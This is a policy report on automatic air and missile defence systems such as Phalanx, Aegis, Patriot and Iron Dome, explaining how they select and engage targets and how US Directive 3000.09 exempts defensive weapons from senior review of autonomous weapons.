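# Automatic air and missile defence as an accepted exception to human control of weapons

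## Automatic defensive weapons and the idea of human control

Automatic air and missile defence systems are weapons that find incoming missiles, rockets, shells or aircraft, usually by radar, and can shoot at them without a person approving each shot. Armed forces have had them for decades. In a typical engagement at sea, an anti-ship missile approaches a few metres above the waves, so low that the crew learn of it late. The ship has a gun with its own radar, such as the American Phalanx. The gun's computer determines that the object is closing, that it is on course to hit the ship and that its speed is within preset limits. The gun then turns and fires while a sailor who can stop it watches from a console.

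Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over rules to keep people in control of weapons. Most proposals would allow automatic defensive guns, even though these pick their own targets. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns on autonomous weapons, counts Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper among the early examples, but grants in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that they have raised comparatively few legal and ethical concerns. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that dozens of militaries use missile defence systems of this kind and that they are broadly accepted.

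Even strong advocates of human judgment tend not to demand it for ships' defensive guns. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on service as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, where an order to fire on the wrong location left two Rangers wounded. Ramos wants a person behind every lethal decision in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, because sensors can tell objects apart in an empty sky but cannot do so reliably in a ruined street. This reasoning would apply equally to attacking and defending weapons over an empty ocean, so it is broader than the reasons governments usually give.

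Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts are among the dissenters. They catalogued 28 air defence systems for Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* and argued that automation has already made human control of such systems meaningless under some conditions, and that diplomats debating future "killer robots" have hardly noticed.

Automatic air and missile defence is exempted, in writing or tacitly, from requirements of human control or special review. This exemption has no official name, so this report calls it the "defensive exception". The best-known written version is that of the US Department of Defense, which waives its special senior review when a person supervises the weapon, the target is equipment, the defence is local, and the attack is too fast or too large to handle shot by shot.

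### The family of systems

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has the fullest public count. It estimates that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems and that 63 of them had more than one type. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory developed the first such system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The oldest model still in use in 2017 was the Soviet S-75 Dvina, which entered service in 1957. Radars and computers have improved greatly since the Mark 56, but the systems still work on the same principle. A radar finds and tracks threats, and a computer ranks them and aims the weapon.

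Close-in weapon systems are the last defence of a ship or base. Two such guns, Phalanx and Goalkeeper, protect only the area immediately around them. At sea, Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats. Its land version, Centurion, engages only projectiles in the air, and SIPRI's researchers attribute the difference to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

Longer-range air defence uses missiles launched from ships or from the ground. Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships, links radar and weapons for both attack and defence, and was in service by 1988. Patriot, an American land-based system, shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents during the Iraq war of 2003. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 of them at once, out to 250 kilometres. Britain's Rapier, a much smaller system, took six seconds from detecting a target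 to launching a missile.

Rocket interception is a specialised form of local defence, although "local" is a loose term for a system like Israel's Iron Dome, which can cover a border or a city. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land and uses that prediction to determine whether the rocket is worth intercepting.

Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles automatically. A sensor detects an incoming anti-tank missile or rocket, and the system fires a small rocket or a shotgun-like blast at it. The oldest in SIPRI's data dates from 1978. Israeli forces used one called Trophy on their Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014, and reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. These systems fit the idea of human control less easily than other automatic defences do. SIPRI found 17 models that physically destroy or deflect the incoming weapon, and all of them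 carry out the whole sequence alone. The crew can switch the system off, but there is too little time for a person to authorise the shot or even to supervise it.

SIPRI counted 154 systems with some automatic targeting function. Of these, 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement, and they were mainly defensive systems for protecting ships, ground installations or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Another 50 only provided advice to a human operator. For a further 31, mostly air defence systems, public information did not show whether they could engage without a person's direct involvement.

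### Selecting, engaging and the loop

Under the American definitions that much of the debate has borrowed, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects and engages targets. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The department does not define "engage", which in ordinary military use means to fire at something or to apply force to it in another way, for example by jamming.

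A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank potential targets, choose when to fire, and steer itself to the target. A missile that homes in unaided on the aircraft its pilot chose is semi-autonomous. An *autonomous* weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised* system is an autonomous one with a person who can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx, with a sailor watching it, is therefore both autonomous and operator-supervised.

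Under the department's definitions, an officer who switches on a close-in gun has not selected its targets. An operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class or type. The gun fires at anything fast that flies at the ship, which is clearly a class. In other cases, it is less clear how tightly bounded a group must be. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes drones sent against a particular tank formation that has scattered by the time they arrive, where it is hard to say whether the operator's choice still covers the separate tanks.

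These categories are better known by the names in a typology that Human Rights Watch published in 2012. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon selects targets and applies force only on a human command, "on the loop" if the weapon acts under the supervision of someone who can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts without any human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively.

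This rough match causes confusion. The same primer reports that the United States is not known to have lethal autonomous weapon systems in its inventory. Yet DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said the department had been working with autonomous weapon systems for decades, "from Aegis destroyers to ship- and ground-based Phalanx defense systems". Both statements can be right, because the primer reserves the term for weapons with no supervisor, while Hicks used the wider definition. Soldiers get confused too. In 2021 an army colonel who set requirements for counter-drone weapons said that Pentagon policy required him to keep a person in the decision cycle. CSIS pointed out that it did not, and that it exempted some of those weapons from its extra review.

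Many air defence systems have one mode in which the operator must approve every launch and another in which the system fires within set limits and the operator can only abort. Crews of Patriot or Iron Dome can choose between the modes according to the threat. According to SIPRI, the US Navy reserves the fully automatic mode of Aegis for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" therefore describe how a crew is operating a weapon at a given moment. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, classifies the weapon itself, so it treats a system with both modes as an autonomous weapon system even if its crew have approved every shot it ever fired.

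These definitions may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. As of early December the department does not appear to have published a replacement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that states still have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

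### Two standards for the human part

Knowing where the person sits does not tell anyone whether that person is doing enough. Two phrases compete to set the standard.

"Meaningful human control" is meant to be the stricter term. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined it in 2013, and campaigners generally want such control over each use of force. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. States agree at least that nobody should hand decisions on the use of force to a machine "without any human control whatsoever", but they do not agree on what makes control meaningful.

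Bode and Watts, in the Drone Wars UK report, set three conditions for meaningful human control: the operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. A sailor operating the Phalanx, with only seconds to act, would struggle to meet the third condition. The commander, however, could be said to have plenty of control, having decided when to switch the gun on, where to sail and which target speeds it should react to. The word "meaningful" does not specify whether to assess the sailor's control or the commander's, and the verdict on the gun depends on that choice.

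The US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define the phrase. In a 2018 white paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. According to Just Security, the United States had already told other governments in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard requires human involvement in a broader set of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

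The two phrases are open to interpretation for different reasons. The United States left its own phrase open on purpose, so that the same rule could cover a torpedo and an air defence battery. Supporters of "meaningful human control" have not agreed on a definition. In practice, the difference between the phrases matters most for automatic defensive weapons. A Phalanx can meet the American standard without anyone making a decision about a particular missile, provided that people judged well when they designed, tested and switched on the gun. That is much harder to argue under a standard that applies to each use of force.

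Allied governments have added their own wordings. The Cove lists "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, where another defence document uses "meaningful human control", and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO. None of these wordings sets a minimum decision time or a maximum number of targets that one person may supervise.

### "Automatic" and "autonomous"

Some specialists would exclude Phalanx from this discussion because they consider it automatic rather than autonomous. In their usage, an automatic machine follows fixed rules written by its makers, while an autonomous one learns or works out for itself how to respond. SIPRI's researchers describe the question as still debated and have some sympathy with this view. The targeting software they surveyed compares sensor data with stored criteria and cannot learn new kinds of target in the field. As of 2017, militaries had used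 machine learning for target recognition only in experiments, partly because nobody could follow how a trained system got from its input to its output, or be sure how it would treat something unlike its training data.

This contrast has some merit. An engineer who knows Phalanx's rules can predict how it will respond to an object on a given course and at a given speed, and nobody can predict a trained network's response with the same confidence. But a predictable rule can still be the wrong one, since Phalanx fires on any object that meets its criteria, whatever it is and whoever is in it. Fixed rules can also control quite aggressive weapons. The Israeli Harpy, a drone several decades old, can circle over an area for up to nine hours, compare the radar signals it picks up with a stored library, and dive on a match. CSIS cites it as evidence that ordinary software is enough for a high degree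 of autonomy.

The Congressional Research Service observes that the US definition of an autonomous weapon system depends on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. It does not mention machine learning. Under this definition, a gun that follows simple rules but selects its own targets, such as Phalanx, is an autonomous weapon system.

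How a government defines "autonomous weapon" determines the form of its exception for defensive weapons. The American definition includes Phalanx, so the Pentagon has to exempt such weapons explicitly, under conditions that anyone can read and test. A government that reserved "autonomous" for adaptive machines could use the same gun without stating any conditions.

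## How Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome decide to fire

Whether a weapon selects its own targets depends on what the crew and the software each do between the first radar echo and the shot. Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome go through much the same steps, but they differ in which ones a crew can take over and in how much people must decide before an attack begins. Their software mostly follows fixed rules. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a speaker described an operator switching on such a system when too many missiles are about to hit the ship.

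### The common chain

A U.S. Navy training manual describes nearly the whole sequence in its account of the Ship Self-Defense System, software that links a ship's sensors to its short-range weapons. The software combines detections from several radars, from receivers that pick up an attacker's emissions, and from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer in code. It builds one track for each object, ranks the tracks by threat and helps match weapons to them. Depending on the setting, it then either recommends that the operators engage or fires, jams or launches decoys by itself.

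People decide where the radar stands and which part of the sky it searches. The radar picks up echoes from waves, rain and birds as well as from missiles, and software discards the ones that behave like clutter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a further filter, "drop-track", that Aegis crews can activate. It removes tracks from the operators' screens if they meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as echoes from bad weather. This keeps the screens readable, but an operator is unlikely to question a track that has disappeared.

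Successive radar echoes from one object make up a track, a running record of its position, height, speed and course. Computers do almost all of the tracking. Aegis can follow more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Tracking errors carry over into every later step. Two aircraft flying close together may appear as one track, and radar interference can produce a track where there is no object, as it did for a Patriot unit in Iraq in 2003.

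The computer classifies a track (decides what kind of object it is) and identifies it (decides whose it is) by comparing it with stored criteria for speed, location, IFF replies and electronic emissions. In many systems a person can do either by hand or change the label. A correct coded IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little, because the equipment may be broken or the aircraft may be civilian. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned officers of this. It advised them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact and, if time was short, to assume it was an enemy.

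The computer then works out how dangerous each track is, mainly from where it is heading and how soon it could arrive, and which gun or launcher could reach it. People have more to contribute at this stage. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, says the human part of the decision cycle is to add outside information and context and apply the rules of engagement. For example, a crew may know that a friendly squadron is due home early, which a radar cannot detect. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) is sceptical about how well crews do this when the computer is handling everything else.

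The next step is the decision to fire. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertuccelli (2004) distinguishes management by consent, in which a person must approve each shot, from management by exception, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. Both can use the same sensors, tracking software and missile, and may differ only in the position of one switch.

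After the shot, the system checks whether the target is still coming. A person may be able to call off the engagement or abort a missile in flight. In a fully automatic mode, the system then starts the sequence again and can engage another target without a new order.

An operator who approves a shot is therefore approving the result of a long calculation, most of which they could not see. This is one reason some critics focus on decisions made before a weapon is used. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that designers have largely fixed the conditions for meaningful oversight by the time a weapon enters service, so the military should certify a system before it awards the contract. The argument is strong for steps such as tracking, which no crew can take over, but weaker for settings such as speed limits and engagement modes, which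 crews change in the field.

### Phalanx

Phalanx carries its gun and radars on one mount. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, it combines a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with a search radar that looks for hostile objects and a tracking radar that aims the gun. It works without help from the rest of the ship. The later versions fire 4,500 rounds a minute.

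When the search radar picks up an object, the computer tests its approach, course and speed. The course test is simple geometry. An object at distance *r*, flying in a straight line at an angle θ to the line joining it to the ship, will miss by *r* sin θ. At 4 kilometres, an object flying one degree off the direct line will pass only about 70 metres from the ship, while one flying ten degrees off will pass almost 700 metres away. The gun's cut-off is not public. The lower speed limit excludes birds and slow aircraft.

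Once a track passes, the tracking radar takes over and the gun turns towards the point where its shells and the target should meet. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives a muzzle velocity of 1.1 kilometres a second and a range of 300 metres to 5 kilometres. At that velocity, a shell fired at a missile 2 kilometres away and approaching at 300 metres a second takes nearly a second and a half to reach it, and the missile flies more than 400 metres in that time. Small errors in aim matter a great deal at such speeds, so the gun deliberately scatters its shells a little.

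Phalanx also corrects its aim while firing. Its radar tracks the target and the outgoing shells at the same time, the computer measures the gap between them, and the gun adjusts to close it. The U.S. Navy calls this closed-loop spotting and regards it as the gun's main technical achievement. Older gun crews corrected their aim by watching for splashes, but Phalanx makes its corrections continuously during the burst, and no person could take part in them.

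The crew operate the gun from a panel near the mount or from another in the combat information centre, the ship's operations room. A U.S. Navy training manual describes two primary modes. In automatic mode, the program determines which object is the threat, engages it and assesses whether the gun has destroyed it. In manual mode, the gun does everything up to the shot and then displays a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires. Even in this mode, nobody aims the gun or searches for the target by hand, and the operator only decides whether to fire on a target that the program has chosen. There is also a manual override, which the Navy describes as a way for the operator to disengage a target. The operator can use it to hold fire when the gun is in automatic mode.

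Phalanx's newest version, Block 1B, adds a thermal camera and can fire at boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. An older U.S. Navy fact file describes the gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft but "man-in-the-loop" against these newer targets. A later version, *MK 15* (2021), still ties the automatic functions to anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft and lists the other targets separately. The same gun can therefore be autonomous against one kind of target and semi-autonomous against another. The likely reason is that its tests for identifying threats work well only for targets that nothing harmless resembles. Hardly anything harmless flies straight at a warship at 300 metres a second just above the water, whereas a fast boat coming towards a ship may be a smuggler, a fisherman or a coastguard.

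The National Research Council noted in 2001 that Phalanx was originally completely autonomous but that the Navy had since integrated it into the Ship Self-Defense System and some Aegis ships. According to FAS, the command system on these ships controls the gun's sensors, mode and rules of engagement. An officer may use that system to set the behaviour of Phalanx and several other weapons.

### Aegis

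Aegis defends a much larger space than Phalanx, with missiles that can hit an aircraft long before the crew can see it. It therefore encounters more kinds of objects, including airliners and friendly jets, and its designers gave the crew finer control over what the computer may do. *Fire Control Systems*, a U.S. Navy training text, describes Aegis as the Navy's first system capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare. Operators manage its radar, its command and decision computer and its weapons control through "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions.

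A doctrine statement is an if-then rule that a crew enters ahead of time. Kahn and colleagues describe the main kinds, which can cover separate steps of an engagement. With no rules active, sailors manually label each track as friend, unknown or hostile. Under an IFF doctrine, the system automatically challenges anything inside a chosen area. Under an identification doctrine, it automatically labels tracks based on location, speed, course and IFF reply. A crew can activate these doctrines singly or together with the drop-track filter.

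Two further doctrines concern firing. Under "Auto SM", named after the Standard Missile that Aegis ships launch, the computer picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must then engage by hand. Despite its name, this is management by consent. Under "Auto-Special", a form of management by exception, the ship fires at threats that meet the set parameters without any action by the crew, though a person can halt the engagement.

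Suppose, as an invented example, that a crew expects missile attacks from a coast to the east. They might set a rule that the system automatically engages any track that is flying faster than 240 metres a second, below 150 metres in altitude, on a bearing between 40 and 110 degrees and within 30 kilometres, and that has given no friendly military IFF reply. A track must meet all five conditions at once.

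| Condition | Rule | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | over 240 m/s | 300 m/s: met | 150 m/s: not met |
| Altitude | under 150 m | 5 m: met | 2,500 m: not met |
| Bearing | 40° to 110° | 75°: met | 82°: met |
| Range | under 30 km | 20 km: met | 24 km: met |
| Friendly military IFF reply | none | none: met | none: met |
| Result | | ship fires unless a person stops it | no automatic action; the track stays with the crew |

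Track 1 behaves like a sea-skimming missile, and Track 2 like an airliner climbing away from a coastal airport. The airliner meets three of the five conditions because it is in the watched sector, is within range, and gives no military reply, since it carries no military transponder. Only its altitude and fairly low speed protect it from this rule. If the crew had left out the altitude and speed conditions, perhaps because they feared missiles that dive from above, the ship would have fired at it.

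A friendly fighter with a broken transponder, returning low and fast from the east, would meet all five conditions, even with no fault in the code and the computer applying the rule correctly. The rule would also exclude a real missile that dived from 10,000 metres, so a careful crew would need a second rule, which would match some harmless aircraft too. Writing doctrine therefore largely means guessing in advance what friends, enemies and neutrals will look like on radar.

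These choices are meant to change with the situation, because a rule that suits the open ocean would be dangerous near a busy airport. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. Navy specification for the content of combat system manuals, calls for an explanation of how crews manually insert doctrine to adjust the system's automated reactions to the threat and the surroundings.

In Navy practice, several qualified sailors also take part in identifying a track, according to Kahn and colleagues, and they can do this manually even when the ship is in an automatic mode. The researchers conclude from the Navy's staffing, doctrine and training that it prefers people to make decisions. SIPRI's finding that the Navy keeps the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles is consistent with this. But this preference is the Navy's own, and another navy could use the same equipment quite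 differently.

### Patriot

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and an engagement control station, the cabin where the crew work. Bertuccelli describes two main roles in the cabin. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides on engagements, and the tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

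Officers make some of the most important decisions before the crew sit down at the console. Patriot's radar covers a sector of the sky rather than a full circle, so they must choose which way it faces. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a U.S. Army field manual from 1997, tells planners who expect ballistic missiles to point each battery towards suspected launch sites, because the system processes a missile more reliably the closer it flies to the centre line of the sector. If they expect aircraft, the manual tells them to make the batteries' centre lines cross, which concentrates fire and helps against jamming. It also tells them to hold back at least four of a battery's more capable missiles in case of a second wave. If officers misjudge the threat, the computer gets worse data, and the crew cannot correct that during an attack.

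Patriot's software classifies each track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored profiles of several kinds of threat. The three most relevant here are aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. Aircraft fly fairly level and can turn. Tactical ballistic missiles descend steeply from a great height at several times the speed of sound. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so they fly towards the radar. The software's exact thresholds are not public, and the Army's 1997 manual refers planners to a companion volume marked secret for technical details of defence against ballistic missiles.

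The label affects how quickly the crew must respond and when it may fire. A ballistic missile calls for the fastest response. An anti-radiation missile threatens the crew's own radar, so the crew may be entitled to fire in self-defence. An aircraft leaves more room for checking because it may well be friendly. A wrong label can therefore move an object into a category with looser rules for firing, as happened in 2003, when a Patriot classified a British jet as an anti-radiation missile.

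When the target is an aircraft, the crew or the computer must also identify whose it is. A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists separate settings for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual. The debate about human control tends to miss the combination of semi-automatic engagement and automatic identification, in which a person approves every shot but the computer assigns the identities. The operator's screen, as Bertuccelli describes it, colours friends green, unknowns amber and hostiles red. An operator who fires at a red symbol without checking why it is red has authorised the shot but left the key decision, whether the aircraft is hostile, to the computer.

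In semi-automatic mode, the officer can check the IFF result, ask the system for the track's flight history, consult other sources such as radar aircraft, and, for a missile, examine an ellipse on the display that marks where it is predicted to land. The crew then select a launcher, the system loads the target data into the interceptor, and the crew launch it. In automatic mode, the system launches without waiting for these checks. Hawley's diagram of the engagement cycle shows that an operator can abort the interceptor in flight in either mode.

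The target can still change after launch. The newest Patriot interceptor, PAC-3, destroys its target by hitting it, and it switches on its own small radar seeker as it approaches the target's expected position. Hawley believes that in one of the 2003 incidents there was no ballistic missile there and the seeker found a friendly aircraft instead.

A systems engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once an officer gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war, in a region of the sky with little traffic. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, and its algorithms were too "brittle" for that, or unreliable in unusual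 situations. He also objects that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, because operators have few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. A Patriot crew cannot, for example, steer the computer's reasoning with a narrower rule, as an Aegis crew can.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the upgrades against ballistic missiles and the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. By 1997 the Army was instructing units to "fight in the automatic TBM engagement mode" because operators have very little time to decide once the system has labelled a track a tactical ballistic missile (TBM). Kahn and colleagues read similar guidance from 2002 as making automatic engagement the default for Patriot. In the 1997 manual, at least, the instruction appears in a list of advice on ballistic missiles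 only, and batteries can use automatic mode for those alone. That restriction protects less than it seems to, because the computer determines which tracks count as ballistic missiles.

Kahn and colleagues compared the modes of Patriot and Aegis and found that the two systems can do almost the same things, but that the Army habitually relied more on the machine and the Navy more on its sailors. Their comparison rests on unclassified documents, and the Army has changed its training since 2003. Still, it is good evidence that a list of a weapon's modes does not show how much control people have in practice.

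### Iron Dome

An unguided rocket fired at a region may come down in a field, so Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and lets the harmless ones fall. Intercepting them would waste expensive missiles and leave fewer for the next rockets. The guns and missiles on ships hardly need this prediction, because a ship is small and almost anything flying at it is a danger.

The prediction is possible because a simple rocket stops accelerating when its motor burns out. After that, gravity and air resistance determine its path. Leaving out air resistance, a rocket at height *h*, climbing at speed *v* and moving horizontally at speed *u*, reaches the ground after

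*t* = (*v* + √(*v*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

seconds, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, and it lands a distance *ut* further on. Take a rocket at 3,000 metres, climbing at 200 metres a second and moving horizontally at 300. It comes down about 52 seconds later and 15.7 kilometres away. If the radar has measured the horizontal speed one per cent too high, the true impact point is about 160 metres short of the predicted one, which may be the difference between an orchard and a street. A working system has to allow for air resistance too, and it can improve the estimate as the radar collects more echoes. Guided rockets and drones spoil the method, since they can change course after the calculation.

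The computer compares the predicted impact point with a map of areas to protect. People draw that map and can change it, and they decide where each battery stands. They also decide how much margin to leave around a town, since too narrow a margin risks lives and too wide a margin wastes interceptors.

Published accounts disagree on whether a soldier approves each Iron Dome launch. Both versions can be true, because crews can switch between a mode that requires approval and one that does not. With both modes, Iron Dome counts as an operator-supervised system under the US definitions, as Patriot does. Its record cannot be cited as proof of whether effective defence is possible with a person approving each shot unless it is known which mode the crews were using.

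The approval mode also leaves it mostly to the computer to decide which rockets to ignore. The operator is asked to approve interceptions only of rockets that the computer predicts will threaten a protected area. If the computer wrongly marks a rocket as harmless, people may die because the system did not fire. Rules on autonomous weapons govern the use of force, so they barely cover this kind of error.

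### Who determines what

The division of work between crew and machine varies more between the modes of any one system than between the four systems. The table's middle column lists what a crew can do, which in automatic mode may be only stopping a shot.

| System | What people decide beforehand | What people can decide during an attack | What the computer determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | When to switch the gun on; automatic or manual mode; the speeds to which it reacts | In manual mode, whether to fire on a recommendation; in automatic mode, whether to break off | Whether a track passes the tests; where to aim and how to correct the aim; in automatic mode, when to fire and whether the target is destroyed |
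| Aegis | Which doctrine statements to write and activate, with their limits on speed, height, area and IFF reply | The identity of a track; under Auto SM, whether to fire; under Auto-Special, whether to halt the engagement | Which tracks meet the rules; identity, if that doctrine is active; under Auto-Special, when to fire |
| Patriot | Where batteries stand and which way they face; automatic or manual identification; automatic or semi-automatic engagement | In semi-automatic mode, whether to fire; in automatic mode, whether to halt; whether to abort an interceptor in flight | The kind of object; its identity, in automatic identification; the order of threats; in automatic mode, when to fire |
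| Iron Dome | Where batteries stand; which areas to protect; the engagement mode | In approval mode, whether to launch; in automatic mode, whether to stop a launch | Where a rocket will land; whether it threatens a protected area; in automatic mode, when to launch |

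## The exception as US policy and bills write it

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Its latest public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any weapon. It sets duties for everyone who designs, tests, buys or uses autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, and it requires extra approval from senior officials for some autonomous weapons. Defensive systems that meet certain conditions are exempt from this extra approval but not from the directive's other requirements.

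### What the exemption lifts

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when troops can use it outside tests and exercises, and for this the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials verify that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that the weapon completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the same approvals, so a new system resembling Patriot would need them too unless an exemption applied.

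Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons for local defence;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

The department considers these weapons under its ordinary procurement rules, and the other duties in the directive still apply to them. Designers must allow for appropriate levels of human judgment. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The armed services must arrange a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon and certify that its operators have been properly trained. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Garamone (2023) stressed in *DOD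 Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the department's news report on the revision, that the revised directive kept this last requirement. The exemption would give no defence to a crew that shot down an airliner with an exempt gun.

The exemption changes who checks a weapon. Three senior officials must confirm that a non-exempt weapon meets the standard of human judgment, while an exempt one goes through only the ordinary procurement process. The department's rules call for a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only when one of the services or another part of the department asks. In practice, this probably leaves the first judgment about the exemption to the organisation that wants the weapon.

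The exemption depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, so no model of gun or missile is automatically exempt. Commanders must go through the senior review before they modify an exempt weapon or use it in a way the exemption does not cover. A land-based Phalanx that shoots down mortar shells over a base is exempt. If its commander wanted it to fire automatically at people approaching the fence, that use would need the three officials' approval.

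The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review for a weapon outside the exemption in cases of urgent military need. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not let this waiver remove the legal review. The 2023 version omits this limit from its waiver paragraph, but the services still have a separate duty to arrange legal reviews.

### From the 2012 wording to the 2023 wording

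The exemption for local defence dates from 2012. In 2017 the Department of Defense updated official titles and references but left the exemption unchanged. The 2023 revision reworded nearly all of the exemption.

| Element | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "human-supervised" | "operator-supervised" | None, since an operator is by definition a person |
| Target | Anything, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "materiel targets" | Slightly narrower |
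| Type of attack | "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same | None |
| Defence of bases | "manned installations" | "installations with personnel", including defence by a weapon that stands elsewhere | Wider |
| Defence of ships, aircraft and vehicles | "onboard defense of manned platforms" | "onboard and/or networked defense" of platforms with people aboard | Wider |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, in a separate clause | New |

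The directive makes the change from "human" to "operator" throughout. The original definition of an autonomous weapon system, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in 2012, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 definition omits "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so software monitoring a gun would not count as its supervisor.

The new wording on targets changes little in practice, though it looks stricter. Incoming missiles and drones qualify under both versions, and so do crewed aircraft, because they are military equipment even with people inside. The difference would matter only for a target that is neither a person nor equipment, which an air defence system hardly ever has to deal with.

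"Networked defense" is a bigger change. Read literally, the 2012 exemption for "onboard defense" covered a ship protecting itself, and applied less clearly to a destroyer that fired automatically at a missile heading for a nearby aircraft carrier. Under the 2023 wording, the weapon can be on one ship and defend another, or stand some distance from the base it protects. The defence must still be "local", but the directive sets no maximum distance.

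The clause on uncrewed vehicles is the broadest. It requires supervision and a materiel target, but it does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Nor can protecting a crew justify it, because there is no crew. Under this clause, a supervised weapon may defend a deployed drone or robot boat without senior review, even against a slow, solitary attacker that a person would have ample time to assess. The department has a practical reason to want the clause, since a vessel with nobody aboard is easy to seize or sink, but that reason does not depend on a lack of time.

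Specialists mostly played down the 2023 revision. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that it clarified the policy without substantially changing it. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and the new working group, and that it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Both descriptions are fair for the document as a whole, but the revision removed some limits on the defensive exception.

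The 2012 text stated that supervised defensive weapons "may be used" in the ways it listed, which could suggest that other autonomous weapons were forbidden. The 2023 text removed this confusion by stating that the listed weapons do not require the senior review.

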